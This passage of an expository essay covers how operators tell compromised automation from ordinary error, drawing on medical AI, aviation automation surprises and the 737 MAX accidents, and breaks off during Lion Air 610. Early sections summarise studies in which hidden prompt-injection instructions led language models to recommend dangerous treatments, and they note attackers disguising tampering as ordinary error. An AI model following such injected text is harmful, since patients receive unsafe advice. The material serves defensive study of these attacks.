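# How operators tell compromised automation from ordinary error

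## Why wrong output does not reveal its cause

Pilots, ships' officers, plant controllers, drivers and doctors do much of their work through automated systems, and many people now give tasks to AI assistants. All these systems are sometimes wrong. When one is, its operator, the person who supervises or works with it, has to judge why. The system may be unable to handle the case, part of it may have broken, or somebody may have tampered with it. Aviation psychologists, control engineers and security researchers have each studied parts of this problem, mostly separately.

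### One dose, several explanations

In an invented case, a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant how fast to give a patient potassium through a drip, and the assistant answers 100 millimoles an hour. The hospital's protocol allows 10. Even small errors in potassium dosing can cause lethal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, as the preprint *Don't stop the heart* points out.

The answer could be a **competence error**, which is wrong output from an intact system that is working as built but cannot handle the case. Perhaps the language model confused a daily total with an hourly rate. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes real errors of this sort. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, a medical search tool whose maker claims almost two-thirds of US physicians as active users, made mistakes in dosing a heart medication.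 The school lists a dangerously high dose among the tool's errors. Patients who consult chatbots directly run similar risks. Entrevue's *Medications* (2026) reports that France's medicines agency recorded eight cases of adverse effects after AI advice between 2024 and 2026, including two paracetamol overdoses.

It could also be a **malfunction**, which is wrong output caused by the unintended failure of a part, sensor, setting or piece of software. For example, the link to the laboratory might have sent the assistant another patient's blood result. Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a similar case, in which an interface fault at a pharmacy network lasted about 24 hours and added drugs that patients were not taking to their medication lists. An assistant that read those lists could have reasoned correctly and still given bad advice.

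The dose could also come from a **compromise**, where someone has deliberately altered the system's inputs, instructions, memory, tools or code. For example, a document the assistant retrieved might contain a prompt injection, which is text that an AI system is given as material to read but follows as an instruction.

The doctor may also have misunderstood a working system. If the assistant gave 100 millimoles as the total for a day and the doctor took it for an hourly rate, nothing in the machine needs fixing, except perhaps the way it displays units. Aviation researchers use the term "automation surprise" more broadly for cases where automation does, or fails to do, something its operator did not expect, often while working as designed. In an **unauthorised action**, by contrast, the system goes beyond what it was permitted to do, with no outside attacker involved. For example, an assistant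 that may only draft orders could submit the potassium order itself, even with the correct dose.

All these definitions depend on how the output was produced, and the output itself shows little of that. A human colleague who doesn't know the answer tends to hedge or say so. Current AI systems produce fluent text in nearly the same register whether or not its basis is sound (Dykstra, 2026, *Accountable partial understanding*), so the doctor reads the same confident sentence in every version of the story.

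Sometimes only motive distinguishes an attack from an accident, even when the full history is known. In Control Global's *Malfunction or cyber attack* (2019), the control-system engineer Joe Weiss recalls the 2008 outage that blacked out about half of Florida for eight hours. An engineer's actions in a substation started it. No network was involved, so there were no digital traces to examine, and Weiss argues that only the engineer's state of mind ("I'm mad" or "oops") determined whether it was an attack or an accident. Prompt injection is somewhat similar. No component has failed, and the model is following text as it normally does, but the case is a compromise because somebody put the text there on purpose.

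### What each cause calls for

If the potassium answer is a competence error, the doctor corrects it and is wary of the system's answers to similar questions in future. A malfunctioning system needs repair, while a compromised one needs to be isolated so that the attacker cannot keep working through it. Someone also needs to preserve the logs, retrieved documents and conversation as evidence, which restarting or reinstalling, the usual fixes for a fault, can destroy. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about industrial systems, where repair is the correct response to a fault but the wrong one when an attacker is forging the sensor readings.

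Plant staff agree that it matters whether a fault or an attack caused the problem. For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a study of industrial control systems, researchers asked plant operators and security specialists whether they would respond differently if an algorithm identified a fault. One said yes, because there is no need to shut down a whole plant on the assumption of an attack when a fault might have occurred. The researchers warn that mistaking a fault for an attack can cause panic and an outsized response, while mistaking an attack for a fault leads people to underestimate the losses.

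How far operators can rely on a good track record also depends on the cause of an error, because a model that is rarely wrong on clean input can be wrong in most cases under attack. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 12 clinical scenarios through three lightweight commercial models, three times each, with and without hidden instructions added to a simulated patient's messages. When making their main recommendation, the models gave unsafe advice in 4 of 108 clean dialogues and in 102 of 108 with hidden instructions. A smaller test tried to get flagship models of 2025 to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts each and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five, but none did so in a clean dialogue. *Adversarial prompt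 and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar jump for GPT-4, whose rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.50% to 80.60% under a prompt attack.

In these laboratory attacks, the attackers could write directly into the model's input. The results show how much an attacker with that access can change the output, but not how often attackers gain it. They still show why past performance is an unreliable guide to output after a compromise. Someone who had watched the clean dialogues could have correctly concluded that the models were safe about 96% of the time, but that figure would not have applied once the attack began.

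An operator has **calibrated trust** when their trust matches how reliable the system actually is on the task at hand. People mostly learn this from results. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) gave 75 people a picture-recognition task with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each trial, they told participants whether their final answer was correct and asked how much they trusted the aid. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. Learning from results is sensible when a system stays the same, but it works badly against an attacker who leaves ordinary cases alone and changes a few, because the operator sees a long run of successes and no failure to learn from until the harm is done.

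### Noticing, naming and acting

Operators have to notice that something is wrong, identify the cause, and act safely in the meantime. They can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another.

Operators can fail to notice that a system has become less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The system's accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Afterwards, only 6 participants reported unprompted that it had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Yet in the last block, where every AI recommendation was wrong, participants still classified 58% of the recordings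 correctly, which means they rejected more than half of the recommendations. Many of them evidently caught individual wrong answers without concluding that anything had happened to the system.

One likely contributor is **automation bias**, the tendency to accept automated output and underweight evidence against it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason participants adopted bad recommendations. It also makes the cause of an error harder to identify, because people don't look for the cause of an error they have accepted as correct.

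In the pharmacy-network fault, correcting the error and finding its cause were also separate tasks, but the outcome was better. A clinical pharmacist saw two drugs, ticagrelor and atorvastatin, on an inpatient's list for no apparent reason. She confirmed that the patient was not taking them and had them removed. The next day she found a second patient with four unexplained drugs, checked again, and reported the problem to the vendor of the record system, which traced the entries to the network's interface. She had made the first patient safe a day before anyone knew the cause. The evidence for the cause was not on the ward, and the lists alone could not rule out that someone had added the drugs deliberately.

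Weiss goes further and argues that for many incidents the difference between malfunction and attack doesn't matter. His example is a ski lift at Gudauri, Georgia, that malfunctioned in March 2018 and injured 12 people. Officials blamed the equipment. On the same day, researchers found the lift vendor's control systems exposed on the internet. Weiss is surely right about the immediate response, because operators have to stop a runaway lift whatever the cause. But he also wants investigators to learn enough to prevent a recurrence, and for that they need to know the cause, since replacing a gearbox won't keep out an intruder who has the password. Weiss himself wants network security staff on the investigating team alongside the engineers.

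### Scoring the judgement

Signal detection theory is a way to measure how well operators identify a compromise. It sorts each judgement into one of four cells, according to whether the automation was compromised and whether the operator said it was. In every trial considered here, the output is wrong.

| | The cause was compromise | The cause was ordinary (competence error or malfunction) |
| --- | --- | --- |
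| **Operator judges "compromise"** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Operator judges "ordinary"** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of compromised trials that the operator calls compromised, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary failures that the operator calls compromised. Signal detection theory uses the two rates to separate a person's ability to discriminate from a general tendency to give one answer. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies this separation to true and false health news. The standard measure of discrimination is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. An operator with an 80% hit rate scores about 1.7 if the false-alarm rate is 20%, but zero if it is also 80%, because the operator then calls both kinds of failure compromised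 equally often.

An experiment on whether operators can tell compromised automation from ordinary error needs trials of both kinds. If every trial is compromised, an operator who always reports an attack gets a perfect score, and if every trial is an ordinary failure, so does one who never reports an attack. Even with both kinds, the percentage of correct answers can be misleading. If 90 of 100 trials are ordinary failures, an operator who always answers "ordinary" scores 90% without any ability to tell the two apart. *Deceptively simple* describes this problem in research on lie detection.

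Few studies meet this standard. The heart-sound experiment had a failing system and no attacker. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which only 2 of 225 physicians detected that someone had manipulated the AI advice they were reading. The physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when nobody had steered the advice towards harm. The study tested whether physicians noticed manipulation. To learn whether they can tell sabotage from accidental error, the researchers would also need a condition with accidentally wrong advice.

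Field records have a different gap, which is the number of missed attacks. *Malware in the Future?* (2017) drew on more than seven years of cyber events from a US Defense Department security provider, and it acknowledges that this number is unknown there and in other real-world data. Nobody can calculate a hit rate without it.

### What a cue is worth

Suppose the doctor with the potassium answer notices something odd, say that the assistant cites a document nobody in the hospital recognises. How far should that raise the suspicion of tampering? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

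posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a cue appears under compromise than under ordinary failure. The numbers here are illustrative, and no study supplies real ones for this case. If one wrong answer in a thousand comes from compromise, the prior odds of compromise are 1 to 999. If the cue appears in 80% of compromised cases and 4% of ordinary failures, the likelihood ratio is 20. Seeing the cue raises the odds to 20 to 999, a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%.

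Nearly all wrong answers that show even a strong cue of compromise can still be ordinary errors, because ordinary errors are far more common. For example, if 100 of 100,000 wrong answers come from compromise, and 80% of those show the cue, that gives 80 compromised cases. If 4% of the other 99,900 also show it, that gives 3,996 ordinary errors. Only 80 of the 4,076 answers with the cue, about 2%, would then come from compromise.

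A second cue of the same strength multiplies the odds by 20 again, to 400 to 999, or about 29%. This holds only if the cues are independent, meaning that within each kind of case, seeing one makes the other no more likely. If the doctor asks the assistant where the document came from, the reply, whether reassuring or alarming, passes through the same suspect system and may add almost no evidence. The prior matters just as much. If one wrong answer in a hundred came from compromise, the first cue would give a probability of 17%, and both together would give 80%.

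### When to act on a small probability

A 2% chance of tampering can still be enough to act on. Let p be the probability of compromise, F the cost of taking a precaution when there is no compromise (a false alarm), and M the extra cost of failing to take it when there is one (a miss). Taking the precaution has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. The precaution is the cheaper course when

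p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/101, or about 1%, and a single cue already puts the doctor's estimate above it. That would justify minor precautions, such as saving the conversation and asking a pharmacist to recheck the assistant's other dosing answers from that day. If cutting the whole hospital off from the assistant is half as bad as the miss it guards against, the threshold for doing so is one third, and even two cues, which bring the estimate to 29%, are not enough.

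The doctor should withhold the potassium whatever the cause, because the dose is ten times what the protocol specifies. The doctor needs the arithmetic and the threshold only for further steps that make no sense unless someone has interfered.

### When the attacker imitates ordinary error

The likelihood ratio of 20 assumed that attacks look different from ordinary failures, but attackers have a strong reason to make them look alike. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) notes that an adversary can design an attack on an industrial system to mimic a fault, or coordinate several faults in a series. If imitation cuts the share of compromised cases that show the cue from 80% to 8%, while ordinary failures still show it 4% of the time, the ratio drops from 20 to 2 and the probability of compromise after one cue drops from 2% to 0.2%. At a ratio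 of 1, seeing the cue does not change the probability.

In the opioid scenarios from the medical dialogues, Lee and colleagues found inappropriate recommendations at the follow-up stage in 18 of 36 dialogues with hidden instructions, and milder ones in 10 of 36 clean dialogues. Seeing such a recommendation would multiply the odds of tampering by only 1.8. Their subtler attacks promoted treatments with some weak evidence behind them, such as red ginseng, and they concluded that the resulting advice is hard to distinguish from normal model behaviour.

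An attacker who imitates ordinary error has to forgo any harm too strange to pass for a mistake, and may still leave traces. For small power installations such as solar arrays and batteries, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that physical measurements alone do not accurately distinguish faults from attacks, and they combine the measurements with system logs. They tested the method on five case studies, one of which involved a false classification. A doctor at the bedside seldom has logs to read, but can make an independent check by comparing the output with a source that the same fault or attacker could not have affected, such as a printed protocol. The check will show that 100 millimoles an hour is wrong, but the result will be the same whether the cause is a model error, a crossed laboratory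 feed or a planted instruction.

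## Airline cockpits where working automation surprised the crew

The doctor with the potassium answer might have misread a working system. Airline pilots do this often enough that researchers have studied it since the 1980s. Earl Wiener, who surveyed pilots for NASA, reported that crews of computerised "glass cockpit" airliners kept asking what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, followed up his surveys by studying more closely what pilots understood about the automation. They and Charles Billings, another cockpit automation researcher, later wrote a handbook chapter on what they called automation surprises.

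### The flight management system and its modes

In these airliners, a computer called the flight management system can fly nearly the whole route. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe two ways pilots instruct it on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can type in a complete flight path, with altitudes and speeds, on a keyboard with a small screen. They can also use a separate panel of knobs and buttons to dial in a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and press a button for the mode that will achieve it.

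A mode is a rule for flying the aircraft that determines which target the aircraft follows and whether engine power or the angle of the nose controls its speed. In vertical navigation mode, the aircraft follows the climb or descent the pilots typed in without further input, while in level change mode it goes to the altitude set on the panel. Pilots have at least five ways to change altitude. Short labels on the attitude display show which modes are active.

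The system also changes modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or is about to leave its safe speed range. If a pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system reverts to level change mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply. **Mode confusion** is an operator's false belief about which mode the automation is in, and so about what it will do next.

### How a surprise develops

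In Sarter and Woods's account of the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude during the descent towards the runway. Normally the pilot must also pull the altitude knob before the aircraft acts on such an entry. But this aircraft had come within 200 feet of an altitude entered earlier, and the system had begun to capture it. During capture, selecting a lower altitude is enough to put the aircraft into a mode called open descent.

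In open descent the engines go to idle and the angle of the nose controls the speed, so the aircraft must descend to maintain speed. Altitude limits in the programmed flight path no longer apply. The mode label changed, but a pilot who expected no change had little reason to look at it. The aircraft sank much too fast, and the crew realised what had happened only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. The researchers partly inferred what the pilot knew and expected.

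Crews usually discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display labels. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that pilots mostly notice when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through an altitude where it should have levelled off. They consider the risk greatest when the automation acts without having just been given an instruction, the pilot doesn't fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback.

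In a milder case from the 737 pilots, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. With the autopilot and vertical navigation engaged, the aircraft stayed level when it reached the displayed point for starting its descent. The airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. By then the aircraft was so far above its planned path that the system made it descend at 6,000 feet a minute to regain the path.

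The aircraft reached the mark and did nothing. At first, a failed computer or a tampered flight plan could have looked the same to the crew. They could identify the cause by comparing the old cruise altitude still in the computer with the clearance they had received.

### How much pilots understood

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to find out how common such events were, and 135 replied. It asked them to rate two statements from Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, then to describe actual incidents. About 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, compared with roughly 55% in Wiener's survey, and 45% agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand, compared with about 20%. The researchers say their ratings basically replicate Wiener's, though the second figure is more than double his.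 Only 15% of the pilots replied, so those who had incidents to describe may be overrepresented.

Earlier experience with a glass cockpit seemed to help. Of the pilots new to such cockpits, 72% said the automation still surprised them, compared with 42% of those who had flown one before, though only 19 pilots had that experience.

The incidents often involved vertical navigation, whose calculations pilots could not picture, or mode changes that nobody had commanded. Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected, largely because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software with different required formats. A pilot could type exactly what had worked on the last aircraft and get an error message, even though nothing had broken and the pilot had not exactly misunderstood the system.

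Surveys depend on pilots knowing what they do not understand, so Sarter and Woods also tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on the line and six were finishing their training for it. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers set tasks and asked what the automation would do next. On each routine task, such as changing the route, fewer than six pilots had difficulty. On each of seven other tasks, more than 14 made mistakes. Most of these seven involved unusual situations or predicting what the system would do.

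One question was how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still moving the engines towards takeoff power, and if the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it did so because he believed it was standard procedure, and he did not know why it mattered. A pilot who felt the levers move forward during a real aborted takeoff could easily think the automatic throttle had failed when it was working normally.

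The researchers also staged a real failure by cutting off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, during the approach. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars vanished from the main attitude display. Some pilots looking straight at that display took several minutes to notice, although nobody timed them precisely. These pilots could not predict what working automation would do, and they could also overlook a real fault when the only sign of it was something missing. Several were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

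### A lapse or a failure of coordination

Researchers disagree about why trained people misjudge a working system. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tested two explanations against each other. One, the individual account, is that operators come to trust a reliable system too much. They check it less, attend to the wrong things and lose track of what is happening, and their complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts it. On this account, the remedy is to make operators more resistant to complacency and automation bias.

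In the sensemaking account, pilots fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch grows too large, then revise it. What they can see and work out depends on the displays, the procedures and the other pilot, so the thinking is spread across crew and machine. On this account, a surprise is a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine, and the remedy is to prepare crews for ambiguous situations and change the design of the automation.

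The data came from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots with a median of 7,500 flying hours. They described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" De Boer and Hurts had already used the survey in *Automation surprise* to estimate that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year. About 90% of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

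De Boer and Dekker looked at three results on which they expected the accounts to differ:

- **Trust.** If overtrust is the problem, even one contradiction should reduce trust considerably. Of the 180 pilots who reported an event, 59% said their trust had not changed at all, and only 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale.
- **Discovery.** On the individual account, a complacent pilot should need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem. But 89% said they had noticed it themselves, 7% credited an alerting system and 5% the other pilot.
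- **Causes.** The individual account implies too much trust and poor awareness of the situation, while the sensemaking account implies a lack of knowledge about the automation. Pilots could name several causes. They named system malfunction in 63% of events, wrong manual input in 24% and lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19%. The paper gives 12% for too much trust and 8% for poor situational awareness.

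The paper concludes that all three results favour sensemaking. The trust result does count against a strong version of the individual account. The discovery result is much weaker evidence, because the survey asked pilots about times they had been surprised, and people usually notice their own surprise. Pilots could not report events they never noticed.

The comparison of causes mixes percentages of different totals. The 12% for overtrust and 8% for poor situational awareness are shares of the 315 causes that pilots named, whereas the 63% is a share of the 180 events. As shares of events, the first two figures become 21% and 14%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, as it appears to be, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. Answers to a separate question about surprises in general do support the paper's conclusion, with lack of knowledge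 averaging 3.1 on a six-point frequency scale and overtrust 2.9, but the gap is small.

### When pilots blame the machine

The 63% is the survey's most useful number for diagnosis and the hardest to interpret. De Boer and Dekker do not believe that the equipment failed in most of these events. They argue that certified aircraft systems are very reliable, so a pilot who reports a malfunction has more likely misunderstood a system that was working as designed. The pilots' other answers give this reading some support. At least a fifth of them must have both blamed a malfunction and reported no loss of trust, which would be odd if they thought the system had broken.

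Still, nobody inspected the aircraft. The authors infer that these systems were working because such systems are generally reliable, but real faults can cause surprises, so a fault is more likely during a surprise than during flying time in general. The authors acknowledge that memory and the wish to look competent may also have shaped the answers. A self-report can establish that a pilot was surprised and what the pilot thought the cause was, but not whether the pilot was right about the cause.

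In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) found 234 surprises among confidential reports from 2012 that US crews had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and identified the trigger for 213 of them. Pilots' own actions triggered 66%, and the automatic flight system or other equipment apparently triggered 24%. If the proportions were similar in the Dutch events, most of the pilots who blamed a malfunction were wrong. The comparison is rough, because crews choose which events to report and the reports rarely contained enough information to confirm a claimed malfunction.

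Some kinds of surprise were more clearly linked to equipment than others. The counts in this table are calculated from Trippe and Mauro's percentages and leave out weather and other causes.

| What surprised the crew | Events traced | Set off by pilots' actions | Set off by equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot disconnected | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Unexpected mode change | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong course | 35 | 25 | 8 |
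| Wrong altitude | 31 | 26 | 3 |
| Data disappeared from the flight plan | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Autopilot disconnections were about ten times as common among surprises set off by equipment as among those set off by pilots. A disconnection is therefore evidence of an equipment cause, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, though this estimate rests on ten events. Pilots' actions had led to all 11 traced cases of vanishing flight-plan data, even though such a loss looks like a computer fault.

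A surprise can also involve both an equipment fault and a misunderstanding by the crew. In a fifth of the surprises that pilots triggered, they were trying to cope with an equipment problem. In about half, they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control.

A surprise shows only that the system did not behave as the operator expected. The system may have failed, or the operator may have expected the wrong thing, and the surprise feels much the same in both cases. Deliberate interference with the avionics is a third possible cause, but none of these studies tested whether pilots could recognise it.

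Pilots often cannot explain a working system's behaviour, even from a written account. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots short descriptions of surprises and asked for possible causes, and 178 pilots gave usable answers. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn, as could happen for the same reasons to a pilot flying by hand, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. That share was 49% when the aircraft kept climbing because it was already capturing an altitude and did not respond to a new one, and 21% when a programmed descent missed its altitude restrictions. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation explained the differences between pilots.

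### Whether the remedies help to name the cause

The most common problem is a system that does what the pilot told it to do rather than what the pilot meant, and better displays would probably help most with this. Trippe and Mauro call for displays that clearly show the programmed and predicted flight path. With such a display, the crew that had left the old cruise altitude in the computer might have seen in advance that the aircraft would not descend. The display would also help crews recognize faults, because if the aircraft departs from the path shown, a fault becomes more likely than a mistaken entry.

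But the same computer would draw the predicted path and fly the aircraft, so false position data could make both wrong together. An independent check has to come from elsewhere. Air traffic controllers often provide one, and they noticed 63% of the course deviations in the US reports before the pilots did. A controller can tell the crew that they are off course but usually can't tell why.

Training addresses the cause more directly. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn what each mode controls, where its data come from, which targets it pursues and what happens when it reaches or misses them. A pilot who knows that the system may stop accepting new altitudes during a capture has an ordinary explanation to check before blaming a fault. A pilot who knows which instrument supplies the data also knows what to compare that instrument with. The proposal is plausible, but the study did not test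 it, and a pilot who is good at finding ordinary explanations might explain away a real fault. Training managers also told Woods and Sarter that learning the systems takes more time than airlines have for training, and that pilots learn some modes only once they are flying passengers.

Switching to simpler automation is mainly a way to recover. In the US reports where the level of automation was clear, pilots took manual control after 45% of surprises and used some form of automation to recover from the rest. When vertical navigation had been in use, 42% of crews took manual control, 22% set targets on the panel, and 32% resolved the problem and stayed in the same mode. If the aircraft behaves normally on panel targets, the problem is probably in the programmed path or in the crew's understanding of it. This does not rule out a faulty sensor, because bad sensor data can affect simple and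 complex functions alike. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automatic control function.

Stepping down to less automation can require knowledge that the pilot lacks. One crew in the 737 survey had to turn away during an approach. They tried two other modes, neither of which would engage, and then turned off all the automatic flight systems. When Sarter and Woods asked their 20 simulator pilots how to leave the same approach mode, seven knew no way to do it, and another seven listed some methods that work and some that do not. A pilot who tries a method that does not work has another reason to suspect that the system has failed.

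## The Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor and several alarms

The survey of Dutch pilots found that most automation surprises end with the aircraft undamaged. Two on the Boeing 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, ended in crashes that killed 346 people. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another of the airline's crews had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. Investigators could compare the three flights using recorder data, which the surveys of surprised pilots did not have.

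### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that the larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing's remedy included new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (**MCAS**), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Pilots call moving the stabiliser "trimming", and they normally do it to relieve the force on the control column.

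The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, explains that two flight control computers alternated from one flight to the next, each using the sensor on its own side. On all three flights, the false reading came from the left sensor.

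MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. It then trimmed nose down for up to about 10 seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse this with thumb switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed down again. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the cycle kept repeating. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully reverse the trim each time. If they didn't, the next activation began with the aircraft already trimmed nose down.

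Pulling back on the control column normally stops the motor from trimming nose down, but Boeing designed MCAS to keep working while a pilot pulled. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, point out that pilots who don't know which system is trimming can't predict whether pulling will help. The sure way to stop the motor was to use a pair of cutout switches behind the thrust levers. These disabled both MCAS and the thumb switches, so pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

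At the time of the Lion Air flights, neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS. The crews did have a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, meaning one that moves without a command, and it included the cutout switches.

### One false angle, several alarms

The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Several systems used that number, and each produced its own warning.

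| What the crew noticed | How the false angle caused it |
| --- | --- |
| Stick shaker, a vibration of the control column that warns of a stall | The stall-warning computer calculated that the wing was about to lose lift |
| Messages that the two pilots' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed | The left air data computer uses the angle to correct its pressure readings, so its results no longer matched those on the right |
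| A "feel differential pressure" light | A system changes the force on the column at high angles, and the light comes on if this lasts more than 30 seconds |
| Repeated nose-down trim | MCAS acted on the angle once the flaps were up |

None of these signs identified the faulty sensor. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a message when the two sensors' readings differed by 10 degrees or more. The delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. The message would have shown pilots the common cause of the other warnings, although its checklist contained no actions.

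An attacker who forged the same sensor value would have set off the same alarms, so a crew could at best have used the pattern of alarms to trace the problem to the sensor.

### The crew that landed

On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Denpasar, Bali, for Jakarta. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the whole flight. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the stabiliser moved nose down for 10 seconds after the flaps came up, and the pilots trimmed the nose back up. They countered several more movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain then used the cutout switches.

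He also switched the power back on as a test. The problem returned almost at once, and he cut the power again. This showed that the fault acted through the trim motor, but it did not show what was commanding the motor. The crew worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and runaway stabiliser, then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. FlightGlobal reports that the Indonesian inquiry called the decision to continue to Jakarta "highly unusual".

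The cutout worked without a correct diagnosis because it blocked all automatic trim commands, whether they came from MCAS or a failed autopilot. The pilots needed only to recognise that the trim was moving by itself when it shouldn't, and even that took them several movements. One reason may be that a 737's trim often moves by itself in normal operation, because the older speed trim function adjusts it, mostly during take-off and climb.

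### What the log left out

After landing, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude messages and the feel-pressure light in the maintenance log. He left out the stick shaker because, according to FlightGlobal, he believed it was a symptom of the other problems. In fact, the stick shaker and the problems he listed were all symptoms of the bad sensor. He also left out the runaway stabiliser and the cutout switches. Because he chose what to log based on his own explanation of the fault, a reader with a better explanation would not have had the evidence for it.

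The engineer in Jakarta worked from those entries, flushed the left air-pressure modules and cleaned an electrical connector on the computer that controls column forces, and the tests afterwards passed. The manual's steps for an altitude disagreement listed the angle-of-attack sensor fifth among six parts to repair or replace, and called for inspecting it visually without measuring the angle. KNKT concluded that only the repair tasks for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors could have fixed the problem, but the crew could not report that disagreement because the message was missing. A note that the stick shaker had run continuously might have led the engineer to the stall-warning system, and from there to the sensor.

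Engineers had been trying to fix a different fault since 26 October, when the captain's speed and altitude displays began to go blank. In Manado and Denpasar they ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased stored fault messages once the tests passed. On 28 October the engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor. The old sensor was faulty, with a coil whose circuit broke below about 60°C. The computers could detect that its signal was invalid, and the displays showed warning flags in place of the readings. The replacement was a used part that a Florida workshop had repaired. Its signal was 21 degrees wrong but looked valid, so the aircraft could not detect the fault, and the self-test reported no current faults.

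A check of the sensor's readings during installation should have revealed the error. The engineer did not record the readings, and the photographs later given to investigators as evidence of that check showed a different aircraft's computer.

According to a summary by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Indonesian investigators counted the incomplete log entry as a contributing factor because neither the Jakarta engineers nor the next crew knew about the stick shaker or the runaway checklist. The argument is strong for the engineers but weaker for the pilots, because the voice recorder captured no discussion of even the logged problems before the next flight.

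### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and within a minute the first officer called out that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. He asked the controller what altitude the radar showed. The controller said 900 feet, while the captain's display showed 790 and the first officer's showed 1,040. The radar shows the altitude that the aircraft transmits, so this was not an independent check.

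He later also asked for the speed. The controller gave 322 knots, which the radar had calculated from the aircraft's movement over the ground. At that moment an automatic voice was warning of low airspeed, while the captain's own indicator showed 306 knots. The radar speed did not allow for wind, but it was good evidence that the aircraft was not flying dangerously slowly.

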